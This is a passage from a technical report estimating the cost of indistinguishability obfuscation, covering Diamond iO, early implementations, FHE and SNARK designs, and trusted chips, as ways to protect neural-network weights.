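The user can recover the answer by rounding only if the final error is less than q/4, so q has to grow with the depth of the computation. When m = 1,000, each level adds about ten bits to q. A depth of 100 therefore requires a q of about 1,000 bits, compared with a dozen or so for ordinary LWE encryption.

Inserting the input has a similar effect. For each input bit, the user multiplies the encoding by a short preimage K, which turns the error e into eK. With m = 1,000 and entries in K of up to 100, the error can grow by a factor of 100,000, or 16.6 bits. This adds 66 bits to q for four input bits, about 1,060 for 64 input bits, and about 104,000 for the 6,272 bits of the image. These are worst-case bounds. Errors of random sign partly cancel, but the error still grows with each input bit.

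A larger q also requires larger matrices. LWE becomes easier to solve as q grows relative to the errors, so the number of unknowns, n, has to increase roughly in proportion to the number of bits in q. A typical matrix in the basic scheme has n rows and about n × log₂q columns, and each entry has log₂q bits. Doubling the length of q therefore doubles the rows, quadruples the columns and doubles the length of each entry, which makes the matrix 16 times as large. Versions based on polynomials store matrices more compactly, but their matrices also grow faster than the length of q.

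Sora and Enrico acknowledged that the parameters of their first scheme depend on the total input size, and planned to remove this dependence by refreshing the noise partway through, as fully homomorphic encryption already does. Any scheme based on LWE has some noise, but the noise doesn't have to accumulate. Pairings add no noise, but the 2020 construction also used LWE. The streamlined 2021 version dropped LWE, so it has no LWE noise, but it still has the other sources of overhead.

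### How small could an obfuscated program be?

Lu and colleagues proved the first lower bound on how much an efficient obfuscator must enlarge general circuits. For circuits with s gates and many output bits, no efficient iO scheme can always keep the result within

s + s/(b log s) + λ^c

gates, where b is a fixed constant and c can be any constant. The theorem assumes that NP is not contained in BPP. In other words, some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve, even for algorithms that can make random choices. Cryptography is hopeless otherwise, so the assumption costs nothing in practice. It is also the weakest possible one, because if NP were contained in BPP, an efficient obfuscator could output the smallest equivalent circuit, with no overhead at all.

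A shorter version of the proof shows where the extra gates come from, though it gives a somewhat weaker bound. It uses a circuit that outputs many random-looking tables and one more random table, r. Two of the random-looking tables, at positions i and j, are encryptions of r under different keys. One version of the circuit gets r by decrypting table i and the other by decrypting table j, so the two versions behave identically.

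If the obfuscator adds very few gates, the obfuscated circuit has no room to store r separately and must get it from one of the two encrypted copies. Lu and colleagues encode the tables in a way that lets an attacker separate the gates that compute them from the rest. The attacker then checks which table the remaining gates use and learns from this which circuit the owner started with. The obfuscator has to add more gates to hide this.

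The bound is mild. For a circuit with a billion gates, log₂s is about 30, so s/log s is about 33 million gates, or 3% of the total, before dividing by the unspecified constant. For a trillion gates, the share is 2.5%. An owner would accept an obfuscated model that was 3% larger, whereas the illustration with λ^6 gave trillions of steps for a single decryption.

The theorem leaves open whether circuits with a single output bit need any overhead, and whether a constant factor such as 1.5 is achievable. Lu and colleagues also know of no obstacle to their method eventually ruling out iO altogether. It would do so, for instance, if someone showed how to convert any obfuscator with polynomial overhead into one with almost none. This is only a possibility for now, and ruling out iO would contradict the well-studied assumptions behind the 2020 construction.

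The best general schemes come within a factor of two, at least when the program is large. In 2017 Ananth and colleagues obfuscated a Turing machine M with inputs of up to L bits in a file of size

2|M| + poly(λ, L),

where |M| is the length of the machine's description. Earlier designs put M inside the obfuscated circuit, so every bit of it incurred the full overhead. Ananth and colleagues encoded M separately with ordinary cryptography, and obfuscated only a circuit that encodes the input. The size of that circuit does not depend on M. Even several machines can share it.

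The factor of two comes from leaving room in the file for two programs, which lets a security proof move from one program to any equivalent one through tiny changes. The proof writes the second program into the empty space bit by bit, switches over to it, and then erases the first. *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs* (Jain, Jin and colleagues, 2025) shows that programs already close to each other need less room. A program that always outputs 0 needs space for only one copy, and a batch of k programs of equal size needs space for k + 1. The paper also shows how to move the spare room from the file into a public random string.

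The single-token lock falls into the least demanding of these cases because its security proof ends with a circuit that always outputs 0, but ordinary encryption protects the locked model just as well. The strongest versions of these results also need obfuscators whose size does not depend on the input length. Jain and colleagues could build these for all programs only from tools such as a very compact form of witness encryption. The lattice candidate for that tool relies on evasive LWE, though Jain and colleagues knew of no attack on the candidate itself.

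These upper bounds do not quite meet the lower bound, because Lu and colleagues count the gates of an obfuscated circuit, while the schemes for Turing machines are measured by the bits in a program's description. Both leave the same large gap in practice, the term poly(λ, L). If λ is 6,400, as in the table, and the polynomial is only λ³ × L, that term would be about 1.6 × 10^15 bits, or 200 terabytes, for one 28-by-28 image, whatever the size of the model. Even a file that is small enough can be far too slow to run, and Shi and colleagues list concretely efficient iO as an open question.

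## How far are measured costs from a neural network?

Very few teams have built a general-purpose obfuscator and timed it. The programs they obfuscated were all far smaller than even a neural network that recognizes single handwritten digits. The only current implementation project has not yet published a working version of its complete scheme.

### Early implementations

Apon, Huang and colleagues published the first timings in 2014, in *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation*. They followed the 2013 candidate construction, which hides a chain of matrices with a multilinear map. Their test programs were point functions, which are password checks that accept a single secret input. They ran each test once, on 32 cores of a server with a terabyte of memory, and set the security parameter to 52, which they called the smallest "reasonable" value to experiment with.

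| Input bits | Time to obfuscate | Time for one run | File size | Size of the full truth table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17 minutes | 58 seconds | 1.75 GB | 32 bytes |
| 12 | 81 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 9.07 GB | 512 bytes |
| 16 | 6.5 hours | 11 minutes | 31.13 GB | 8 kilobytes |

The 16-bit program contains only 15 AND gates, but its file is so large because it holds 10,368 hidden numbers, each about 25.7 million bits (3.2 megabytes) long. The numbers come from a chain of 16 steps, each with two 18-by-18 matrices. Together, the numbers take up about 33 billion bytes, or 31 GB if a gigabyte means 2^30 bytes.

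To run the program, the user multiplies a row of 18 hidden numbers by one matrix after another, which takes about 5,200 multiplications of these huge numbers. An earlier version of the software multiplied whole matrices together, which took about 17 times as many multiplications. That probably explains why the paper's conclusion still gives 3.3 hours for a run that took 11 minutes in the paper's measurements.

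File size and obfuscation time rise much faster than the size of the program. Going from 8 to 16 input bits made the file 18 times as large and obfuscation 23 times as slow, because a longer input needs more steps, larger matrices and longer hidden numbers. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) recounts that, in theory, the file size for constructions of this kind grows as the fifth power of the formula's size. An earlier analysis gave a power of 10.92. Doubling the formula's size would multiply the file size by 32 under the newer bound and by about 1,900 under the older one.

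Apon and colleagues also published an obfuscated 14-bit point function and challenged others to find its secret input. Daniel J. Bernstein and three colleagues found it in about 17.5 minutes on 22 machines by speeding up the evaluation and trying all 16,384 inputs. They did not have to break any cryptography, and no obfuscator could have stopped them, since anyone can tabulate a function with so few inputs. Apon and colleagues acknowledged that publishing a hash of the secret would protect a point function much more efficiently. They chose point functions because these were the most interesting programs their general method could handle in a reasonable time.

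The implementation used the multilinear map that Cheon and his colleagues successfully attacked soon afterwards, in 2015. Later attacks also worked against some obfuscators built on that map. The 31 GB obfuscated program was therefore less secure than the 52 bits claimed.

Other teams tried variants of the same approach. Banescu, Ochoa and colleagues (2015), in *Idea*, implemented the original 2013 candidate and measured how its time and memory depended on the parameters. A 2016 toolkit called 5Gen let researchers compile a program into matrices and try it with different obfuscators and maps. Its 2017 successor, 5Gen-C, worked with circuits directly. The maps available for these experiments were derived from the 2013 designs, and attackers have broken those for at least some uses.

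In *Implementing BP-Obfuscation Using Graph-Induced Encoding* (2017), Halevi, Halevi and colleagues tried a lattice-based encoding related to the one Diamond iO now uses to insert the input. To keep the work feasible, they left out the random factors that stop a user from mixing two inputs, so their obfuscator could handle only programs that read each input bit once. They reached 80-bit inputs and programs with just over 100 states, where a state is everything the program remembers between steps. A later rank attack broke their scheme as a candidate for iO.

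Reading each bit only once severely restricts a neural network. A neuron that adds up 784 weighted pixels must store a running total. With eight-bit pixels and weights, that total can take up to about 25 million values, so one neuron could need millions of states. A layer of 32 neurons would have to store 32 such totals at once, and the number of possible combinations has more than 200 digits.

### The Machina iO prototype

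Machina iO, part of the Ethereum Foundation research group PSE, announced its prototype of Diamond iO in *Hello, World* (May 2025). Obfuscating a circuit with four input bits could take over six hours and produce a 50 GB file, according to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a Zero Knowledge newsletter accompanying a podcast interview with the team.

A function with four input bits and one output bit has a truth table of 16 rows, which fits in two bytes. The obfuscated file, at 50 GB, is 25 billion times as large. The table would also be more secure, since it hides the original circuit perfectly. A 50 GB file can hold the truth table of any function with 38 input bits and one output bit, so an obfuscator that produces files of this size becomes useful only for longer inputs.

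Even so, the prototype did not obfuscate general four-bit circuits. Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, listed what was missing or doubtful:

- The part that computes on encrypted data could only do linear operations. It could add encrypted values but not multiply them.
- The pseudorandom function designed for the implementation could not be proven secure.
- The file contained an encrypted fixed key, not an encrypted circuit.
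- The hash step that extends the scheme from random-looking functions to ordinary programs was missing.
- The parameters might have been too optimistic for security.

The technique for inserting the input bits, however, worked exactly as in the theoretical construction. The six hours and 50 GB therefore mainly measure the time and memory that this technique needs. We can infer little from them about what hiding a useful program would require, because most of the components for doing so were absent.

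In 2014, Apon and colleagues handled four times as many input bits as Diamond iO did in 2025, and in a smaller file, but they used a map that attackers soon broke. Diamond iO has a security proof, although the proof relies on new assumptions and does not cover the prototype's shortcuts. The file sizes alone therefore don't show that obfuscation got worse.

Machina iO planned to obfuscate and run programs with at least 64 input bits in the third quarter of 2026. The roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, describes this as the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale". A truth table with 2^64 one-bit entries would take up 2.3 million terabytes, so publishing the table would no longer be a sensible alternative. In May 2026 the roadmap put overall completion at 10%, with multiplication on encrypted data still in progress. No public result at 64 bits seems to have appeared by the end of the year.

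### What the 2026 estimate implies

The June 2026 revision of the Diamond iO paper contains estimates for the complete scheme. Its main result is a faster transformation from functional encryption to iO. Suegami and his co-authors estimate that using matrix products instead of recursive encryption makes this step at least 2^118 (about 3 × 10^35) times faster. This step takes less than 10^−31 % of the estimated time for a complete evaluation.

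The percentage is impressive for the transformation, the step that the team improved, but it also means that the complete evaluation takes more than 10^33 times as long as that step. If the transformation took one second, running the program once would take more than 10^33 seconds, or about 3 × 10^25 years, compared with the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10^10 years.

Even if the transformation took a nanosecond instead of the assumed one second, the evaluation would take 10^24 seconds, about two million times the age of the universe. Dividing the work perfectly among a billion processors would still take 32 million years. A nanosecond is roughly the time a processor needs for a few basic instructions, and the transformation must take far longer because it multiplies large matrices.

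A speed-up of 2^118 also sounds as though it should have made the whole scheme vastly faster. It probably did not. Let D be the time for decryption, which makes up nearly all of the new total. If the new transformation takes 10^−33 × D and the old one took 2^118 times as long, the old one took

2^118 × 10^−33 × D ≈ 330 × D.

The total would then have fallen from about 331 × D to D, making the complete evaluation a few hundred times faster. Both published figures are bounds, so the true ratio could be quite different. Further improvement to the transformation would not noticeably reduce the total.

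The paper's formulas give little sense of these magnitudes. For obfuscated pseudorandom functions with L input bits, the ratio of transformation time to decryption time fell from at least about L^5 to about 1/L². At 64 bits, 1/L² is about 1/4,000, but the estimated ratio is nearly 30 orders of magnitude smaller. The difference must come from factors that such formulas leave out.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave a similar assessment in an essay of 29 June 2026. Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin calls obfuscation the final boss of cryptography* reported that he called the running time of iO "literally galactic" and said that schemes with conservative parameters could be expected to run for longer than the lifetime of the universe. He may have relied on the same estimates, so his assessment is not necessarily independent evidence, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty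 of a project that the Ethereum Foundation supports.

The prototype's six hours are consistent with this because they were spent creating the file, whereas the 2026 estimate is for running it. The prototype also lacked the non-linear encrypted computation and the secure pseudorandom function that a complete evaluation needs.

### How large a small neural network is

A classic exercise in machine learning is to recognise a handwritten digit in a 28-by-28 greyscale picture. A simple network for this has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, followed by a layer of 32 neurons and a layer of 10, one for each digit. It needs

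784 × 32 + 32 × 10 = 25,408 multiplications.

An ordinary computer does this in well under a millisecond. The equivalent circuit would need about 11 million gates if pixels and weights are eight-bit whole numbers. A standard multiplier takes about 320 gates, counting XOR as one gate, and adding each product to a running total takes about 125 more. Knowing the weights in advance would allow a smaller circuit, because multiplying by a fixed number is simpler. But an obfuscator like Diamond iO handles the program as encrypted data, so it cannot openly use that simplification.

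For a language model with eight billion parameters, the same method gives about 3.6 trillion gates per token, since each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A computer normally stores intermediate results for the earlier text, so each new token needs only one pass through the network. An obfuscated circuit has no memory, and giving those results to the user in readable form would expose the model's inner workings. The circuit therefore has to process the whole prompt again for each new token, which takes about 3.6 × 10^15 gates for a prompt of 1,000 tokens.

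| Program | Input bits | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| Point function of 2014 | 16 | 15 |
| Digit classifier | 6,272 | 11 million |
| Language model, one-token prompt | 17 | 3.6 trillion |
| Language model, 1,000-token prompt | 17,000 | 3.6 × 10^15 |

The last three rows are rough calculations and could easily be off by a factor of two or three. They leave out the simple operations between layers. The language model's rows also leave out comparisons between tokens, which add a few per cent for prompts of this length.

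The number of input bits and the number of gates are separate obstacles. A 1,000-token prompt is less than three times as long as the digit picture, but the circuit that processes it is about 300 million times as large. Obfuscation is pointless for a one-token prompt, because a table listing the most likely next token after each of the 131,072 possible tokens would need less than 300 kilobytes. The table would grow to about 37 gigabytes for two-token prompts, which is still smaller than the prototype's file, and to nearly five petabytes for three-token prompts.

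An owner could avoid reprocessing the prompt by having the obfuscated circuit return its intermediate results in encrypted form and accept them again with the next query, but this would make the input much longer. In a model built like Llama 3 8B, those results come to about 65,000 numbers per token. At eight bits per number, a 1,000-token prompt would become an input of more than 500 million bits.

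### The input length

Diamond iO's file contains ten short preimages for four input bits. If they account for most of the 50 GB, each is about 5 GB. At the same size per preimage, 64 input bits would need about 650 GB, and the digit picture would need about 63 TB.

Those figures are too low because they ignore the noise that each extra input bit adds. Without a way to refresh the noise, going from 4 to 64 bits could make the modulus 16 times as long and each matrix in the basic scheme 65,536 times as large. The file for 64 input bits would then be about 43 petabytes instead of 650 GB. The real growth would probably be smaller, because the prototype's modulus also has to leave room for noise from other sources. But the range is too wide to usefully predict the resources a digit classifier would need by multiplying the prototype's figures by the number of extra bits.

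The owner could settle for a smaller picture. Reaching the goal of 64 input bits would allow an 8-by-8 picture in pure black and white. A person could still recognise many digits in it, and a model for such pictures might need only a few thousand gates. But such a small model would hardly be worth protecting, since anyone could train a replacement or copy it from its answers. Even the 28-by-28 classifier may be vulnerable to copying. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used queries to recover a digit network with about four times as many parameters, although their method needed inputs and answers much more precise than eight bits.

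### The number of gates

Simply multiplying the 2014 measurements would also be misleading. The digit classifier has about 750,000 times as many gates as the 16-bit point function. If the file grew in proportion, it would take up 25 petabytes, which a large data centre could store. But the theory for that kind of scheme predicts growth as the fifth power, which would give a file of about 10^40 bytes. Both figures are optimistic, because the scheme accepts only formulas, and rewriting a circuit as a formula can make it exponentially larger.

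Because the measurements are so hard to extrapolate, it is more informative to calculate how few operations each gate would have to take. A large GPU performs around 3 × 10^13 simple operations per second. For the classifier to return an answer within one minute, the GPU can use about 160 million operations per gate. For the language model with a 1,000-token prompt, it can use only about 30 operations per gate, even at one token per hour.

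The 2014 point function used roughly three trillion processor cycles for each of its 15 AND gates, if all 32 cores were busy throughout. That is about 20,000 times the classifier's allowance, even though the function took only a 16-bit input and used a security level that cryptographers would not accept today. A processor cycle is not quite the same as a GPU operation, but the difference is small compared with the gap.

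Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) is another point of comparison, because Diamond iO has to run an FHE computation inside its encodings. TFHE, an FHE scheme designed for fast evaluation of single gates, takes around ten milliseconds per gate on one processor core, or some 30 million cycles. The classifier's 11 million gates would take about 31 hours on one core, or about an hour on 32 cores. Generating one token from the language model with a 1,000-token prompt would take one core more than a million years by the same method.

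Other FHE schemes are much faster for neural networks because they work on whole numbers and process thousands of them at once. An obfuscator might eventually use those techniques, but an obfuscated gate would still take far longer to evaluate than the encrypted gate inside it, because Diamond iO needs large matrix multiplications for each step of the FHE computation. The digit classifier would fit within its one-minute allowance only if obfuscation made the computation at most about five times slower. The language model would exceed its allowance by a factor of a million even if obfuscation added no time.

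## What could make it usable for models?

The most promising approach is to obfuscate only a small program and leave the model outside it. Sanjam Garg and his colleagues used this method in 2013 to extend the first iO candidate to deep circuits. To protect a model, its owner would publish the weights encrypted under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the user would run the encrypted model, and the obfuscated program would decrypt the answer.

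Neither the customer nor the owner can safely do that last step. A customer with the key could also decrypt the weights, and an owner with the key could read the customer's results. Bitar and two co-authors at IBM point this out in *Challenges with handling keys for secure AI* (2025) and suggest a decryption service inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). But a customer could still get the weights decrypted by submitting them to the service as if they were an answer. Garg and his colleagues replace the service with an obfuscated program that decrypts only what is proven to be a genuine answer.

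### How an encrypted model gives a readable answer

For a model M, the design has five steps:

1. The owner creates two FHE keys, A and B, encrypts M under each, and publishes both copies.
2. The owner writes a small program that contains key A, obfuscates it and publishes the result.
3. The user runs both encrypted copies on an input x, which gives two encrypted answers.
4. The user produces a proof that both answers come from running the published copies on x.
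5. The obfuscated program reads x, the encrypted answers and the proof. If the proof is valid, it decrypts the first answer with key A and outputs M(x).

The user never needs the answer under key B. The second copy is for the security proof, which must show that nobody can tell whether the owner published M₀ or M₁, two models of the same size that always give the same answers. If there were only one copy, the program would always contain its key, and encryption guarantees nothing once the attacker's file contains the key, even if the key is obfuscated. Having two copies lets the proof change whichever one has no key in the program.

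| Stage | Copy under A | Copy under B | Key in the program | Why nobody notices the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | M₀ | M₀ | A | |
| 1 | M₀ | M₁ | A | Key B appears nowhere, so encryption hides it |
| 2 | M₀ | M₁ | B | The two programs behave identically, so iO hides it |
| 3 | M₁ | M₁ | B | Key A appears nowhere, so encryption hides it |
| 4 | M₁ | M₁ | A | The two programs behave identically, so iO hides it |

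Stages 2 and 4 work only if no valid-looking proof of a false claim exists. If one existed for an encryption of 0 under key A and an encryption of 1 under key B, the program with key A would output 0 and the program with key B would output 1, so the definition of iO would no longer cover them.

Garg and his colleagues avoided this by using a complete record of the computation as the proof. Nobody can falsify such a record, but it is as long as the computation, so the program that checks it would be enormous for a large model. A succinct proof (SNARK) keeps the program small, but false SNARKs generally exist, even though nobody can feasibly find one, so the argument needs a stronger guarantee than plain iO. Ideal obfuscation would be enough, and would also make the second copy unnecessary, but it is possible only with an idealised hash function. Sora and Enrico plan to use SNARKs and describe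 their goal as "indistinguishability/ideal obfuscation".

The owner can also make the small program check for a licence, such as a valid signature on a fingerprint of x. The program could then take the fingerprint as input instead of x, with the SNARK proving that the fingerprint matches x, so the program's input would no longer grow with the length of the prompt.

### What the small program still has to do

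The proof is a long input. Sora and Enrico report that lattice-based SNARKs take up more than 10 KB, or about 80,000 bits, while their 2025 prototype could handle only a few input bits. In June 2025 they called this the biggest bottleneck to checking a SNARK inside iO. The 28-by-28 digit picture has only 6,272 bits, so adding the proof would make a small classifier's input about 13 times longer.

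For the digit classifier, this design would probably also increase the number of gates. The classifier needs only about 11 million gates, while checking a hash-based proof can take a thousand SHA-256 hashes at about 135,000 gates each, or 135 million gates in total. The design makes sense for large models, because the size of the check hardly depends on the size of the model. A language model with eight billion parameters needs about 3.6 × 10^15 gates to process a 1,000-token prompt, 27 million times as many as this check.

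If a GPU has an hour to produce each token, it can perform about 800 million operations for each gate of the check. Without this design, it could perform only 30 for each gate of the model. The 2014 obfuscator used about three trillion processor cycles per gate, so even that insecure scheme would have to become thousands of times faster to run the check within the hour.

Sora and Enrico cite a more encouraging benchmark of the encodings that Diamond iO uses. Evaluating a tree of NAND gates took 643 milliseconds for 128 encoded bits and 9.4 seconds for 1,024, or about five to nine milliseconds per gate. At nine milliseconds each, 135 million gates would take two weeks. But these trees had at most ten levels, and a proof check would have many more, which means more noise, larger matrices and slower gates. The benchmark also covers only computation on existing encodings, not the other parts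 of an obfuscator.

Suegami and Bottazzi (2025) explain that the encodings are also inefficient for arithmetic because noise limits each one to a small number, usually a single bit. Arithmetic on large numbers therefore has to go through Boolean circuits. The Machina iO team wants to replace many of the gates in these circuits with lookup tables, so that the user can look up the result of an operation in one step.

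A different proof system could shorten the input. Some proofs based on pairings are under 200 bytes, but a quantum computer could forge them, and checking one requires a lot of arithmetic on large numbers. Another option is a proof that can be checked only with a secret key, which an obfuscated program could keep hidden, unlike an ordinary one. According to PSE, the choice between public and secret checking was still open in May 2026.

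### Running the encrypted model and proving the result

The user still has to run the whole model under FHE, however fast the obfuscated program becomes. In 2025 work, Jungho Moon and colleagues ran BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters, on 128 encrypted tokens in 10.4 minutes on one GPU. NEXUS, another system published that year, took a reported 37 seconds or so with GPU acceleration. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, an eight-billion-parameter model would take between 45 minutes and 13 hours for each new token.

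These figures are optimistic for a model owner, because both systems encrypt the user's input and leave the weights readable. Garg and his colleagues' design encrypts the weights, so after the first layer nearly every multiplication involves two encrypted numbers, which takes longer. The design also runs a second copy, which doubles the work. Encrypted weights also take up more space. In a common FHE format, a ciphertext of about 25 MB holds 32,768 numbers, or about 750 bytes per number. At that rate, eight billion weights would take up 6 TB, although an owner could use smaller ciphertexts for some of them.

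Software and hardware for fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) are improving quickly. *Updates on HEIR homomorphic encryption* (Kun, 2026) describes a Google compiler that can convert pre-trained models into programs that run on encrypted data. According to *Intel's Heracles Chip Breaks Computing Bottleneck for Encrypted Data* (The Daily Perspective, 2026), the Heracles chip performs basic FHE operations 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than an Intel Xeon server processor. But GPUs are already much faster than such processors, so the chip would speed up encrypted inference that now runs on GPUs by much less. It also has only 48 GB of memory, far less than the encrypted weights of a large model would need.

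The user then has to prove that the run was correct. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues proved a run of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model in under 15 minutes, with a proof of less than 200 kilobytes. The following year, a system called zkGPT proved a run of the much smaller GPT-2 in under 25 seconds. Both proofs cover ordinary inference, whereas a proof of encrypted inference has to cover the much longer FHE computation. If proving time grew by a factor of 1,000, the low end of Drean and colleagues' range for FHE's slowdown, a 15-minute proof would take about ten days.

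Proof systems designed for encrypted data should do better. *Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data* (2026) describes one where checking a proof can take less work than doing the multiplication on unencrypted data. At the smallest matrix size where this is true, producing the proof takes only seconds. Each proof is 183 to 250 kilobytes long. A model built like Llama 3 8B has 224 weight matrices in its layers, so separate proofs would total 41 to 56 megabytes, without covering the non-linear steps. The user would have to compress them into one short proof that they are all valid, which takes still more computation.

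Improvements in FHE and SNARKs would also help obfuscated models, as Sora and Enrico argue. But for now, a large model would take hours or days per token under this design, even if the obfuscated program ran instantly.

### The Machina iO roadmap

Machina iO's 2026 plan leads towards a program that can check a proof and decrypt an answer. The table combines the planned dates with the status notes in an April 2026 version of PSE's roadmap.

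| Milestone | Planned for | Status in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FHE multiplication inside the encodings | First quarter of 2026 | Circuit built, but not yet running on the encodings |
| Noise refreshing with a stand-in PRF | Second quarter | Design settled, nothing built |
| A real PRF inside the encodings | Second to third quarter | Main components built, tuning still needed |
| Obfuscation for at least 64 input bits | Third quarter | Planned |
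| Proof checking inside the encodings | Fourth quarter, into 2027 | Planned |

Noise refreshing matters most for long inputs. Without it, an 80,000-bit proof could need a modulus of more than a million bits. The team wants to replace a noisy encoding partway through with a new one that has a small error. The new error must look random and stay secret, so the obfuscated program has to generate it with a pseudorandom function (PRF) whose key and outputs both stay hidden. If this works, the parameters should grow only with a power of the logarithm of the input length.

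The project is behind its original schedule. In early 2025 Sora and Enrico planned to finish FHE evaluation on the encodings by the end of October and noise refreshing by November. Both were still incomplete in April 2026. Under that month's roadmap, the team can also meet the 64-bit goal with a "concrete estimation" of the hardware and running time instead of a working program.

By August 2026, PSE had tagged only one newer article with iO, a four-part series from May on decryption keys that work for only one circuit. The team had planned to present its 64-bit work at Devcon, Ethereum's developer conference, which took place in Mumbai in November, as Virani reports in *Ethereum's biggest gathering came to India for the first time*. The detailed status notes stop in the spring, so it is unclear how many milestones the team had met by December. Even a working 64-bit obfuscator would have to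 handle inputs more than a thousand times longer before it could check a lattice-based SNARK.

The longer-term goal is a single obfuscated program that everyone can share, which Suegami and Bottazzi (2025) call root iO in *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO*. Several parties would create it together, and it would be secure if at least one of them were honest. Owners could then encrypt their models under its public key and set their own conditions for decryption, without obfuscating anything themselves. Suegami and Bottazzi imagine using root iO to enforce an access policy on a very capable AI model. The policy could, for instance, let the model use medical data to design cancer drugs but not deadly viruses.

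If many models shared one program, the very slow obfuscation would have to be done only once, but anyone who extracted the program's key could decrypt every model that relied on it, including copies downloaded years before. The access policy would also have to use conditions that can be proved, such as that a permission is valid or that a particular filter accepted a request, but no one has a precise test for whether a molecule's description will help somebody make a weapon.

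Suegami and Bottazzi wrote in November 2025 that the missing pieces were "technically concrete" and would make root iO possible without prohibitive overhead if their lattice assumptions hold. That looks optimistic, because their own project estimated in June 2026 that a complete Diamond iO evaluation would still take far longer than the age of the universe.

According to a Turkish news report, *Vitalik Buterin gizli oylama için yeni bir kriptografi yolu önerdi* (2026), Vitalik Buterin sees three ways forward: optimising the lattice constructions, adopting bolder assumptions, or finding methods that do not use lattices. Unchained reports that he plans to discuss one candidate, local mixing, which scrambles a program by repeatedly replacing small groups of gates with equivalent ones. Local mixing avoids the layers of encryption, but it has no security proof based on a well-studied problem.

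Buterin hopes optimisation could eventually cut a run to a day on a powerful GPU. That would be fast enough for his main example, a secret ballot, which needs only one count. A language model that took a day per token would need more than a year to write 500 tokens.

### Obfuscators for special functions

Obfuscators for some simple functions are already fast. Di Crescenzo, Bahler and colleagues timed several that check passwords in *Practical Implementations of Program Obfuscators for Point Functions* (2016). One of these obfuscators publishes a random number u and the value v = u^z mod p, where z is the secret and p is a large prime. To test a guess x, the user checks whether u^x mod p equals v. With a 2,048-bit secret, this took 14 milliseconds and less than a megabyte of storage. The general obfuscator of 2014 took 11 minutes and 31 GB for a 16-bit secret. A version based on lattices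 took less than 2.6 seconds but needed up to 3.1 GB. Another took less than eight seconds and needed only 68 bytes, but its security depends on a much stronger assumption.

A conjunction is slightly more general. It accepts an input if certain bits have required values, and ignores the rest. In 2018 Allison Bishop and colleagues published a simple way to hide both the required values and the positions that matter. For the two-bit pattern "1, then anything", the owner could choose the line F(t) = 3t, which passes through zero at t = 0, and make this table:

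| | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First position | 4 (random) | F(3) = 9 |
| Second position | F(4) = 12 | F(5) = 15 |

The entry for a forbidden bit is random, and the others lie on the line. On input 10, the user draws a line through (3, 9) and (4, 12). It equals zero at t = 0, so the program accepts. On input 00, the line through (2, 4) and (4, 12) equals −4 at t = 0, so the program rejects. For n bits, the owner uses a polynomial of degree n − 1 instead of a line. The real scheme also hides each entry in an exponent, such as g^9, so users can check whether the result is zero but cannot read the numbers.

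A conjunction can in principle serve as a classifier, for example by flagging records with a certain combination of features. But the obfuscation hides the pattern only while accepted inputs are hard to find. Anyone who has an accepted 64-bit input can flip its bits one at a time and learn the whole pattern in 64 runs. Most classifiers must accept many ordinary inputs to be useful.

Linear models fail for the same reason, because queries reveal their weights. These obfuscators suit functions that almost always return "no", such as the check on a secret token. No useful predictive model seems to fit that description, so special-purpose obfuscators could protect the check that controls access to a model, but not the model itself.

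### Adding a small trusted chip

Owners willing to trust some hardware can already hide a small neural network. *OBSCURE* (Mercadier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between the user's computer and a simple secure chip. The computer stores all the values encrypted and sends a few at a time to the chip, which decrypts them, runs a short group of instructions and returns the encrypted results. Each value also carries an unforgeable label for the current run, so the user cannot combine values from different inputs.

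Mercadier and colleagues tested the system on a handwritten-digit network with eight hidden layers of 100 neurons. They estimated that each answer would take 36.7 seconds with a 120 MHz chip. This mode hides the weights but reveals the network's structure. If nobody can tamper with the chip, the scheme achieves the virtual black-box property. The impossibility theorem does not apply because the obfuscated program cannot run without the chip.

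That is far faster than any general-purpose iO scheme, but still too slow for a large model. The network has about 99,000 connections, and each takes about 0.37 milliseconds. At the same rate, a model with eight billion parameters would take 34 days per token. A chip that handled more instructions at a time did not help, because every neuron in these layers depends on all the neurons before it.

Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues, in *HOP* (2017), put a complete processor inside the trusted chip. The owner encrypts the program, and only the chip can decrypt and run it. Programs too large for the chip's memory also use ordinary memory, where the user could learn a lot by watching which addresses the processor visits. The chip therefore hides each access among several others and makes every run last a fixed time. A simple version was about 10,000 times slower than an unprotected processor. Optimisation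 reduced the slowdown to between 8 and 76 times.

*HardCODE* (Saha, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) keeps only a secret key in the protected hardware and also relies on heuristic assumptions about the scrambling steps in ordinary ciphers. It reports very small overheads and calls its system the first practical demonstration of iO. The example is C-17, a standard test circuit with five inputs, two outputs and six gates. Its truth table fits in eight bytes, so it shows little about how the method would work for a neural network.

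All three systems depend on the chip keeping its key secret. Their chips should be easier to protect than the TEEs that attackers have broken because they can be much simpler, and OBSCURE's is also separate from the main processor. But Nayak and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that measure power use or deliberately cause hardware faults, and a customer who has the chip can try both. In OBSCURE, an owner can save time by giving every customer the same encrypted program with a different header. One customer who extracts a key from one chip could then decrypt the model for everyone.

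A trusted chip could also replace the obfuscated program in Garg and his colleagues' design. It would only have to check proofs and decrypt answers, which current chips can do, so the remaining obstacle would be the time that FHE and SNARKs take. The owner would still have to trust the hardware, but the chip would never handle the unencrypted weights.

### Whether iO will improve as FHE did

FHE was also too slow to be practical at first. Craig Gentry published the first scheme in 2009. When he and Shai Halevi implemented a version two years later, refreshing a single encrypted bit took up to 30 minutes, and an FHE computation may need such a refresh after every gate. Kun (2024) reports about one millisecond per gate. That is nearly two million times faster than 13 years earlier, though the hardware and security settings differ.

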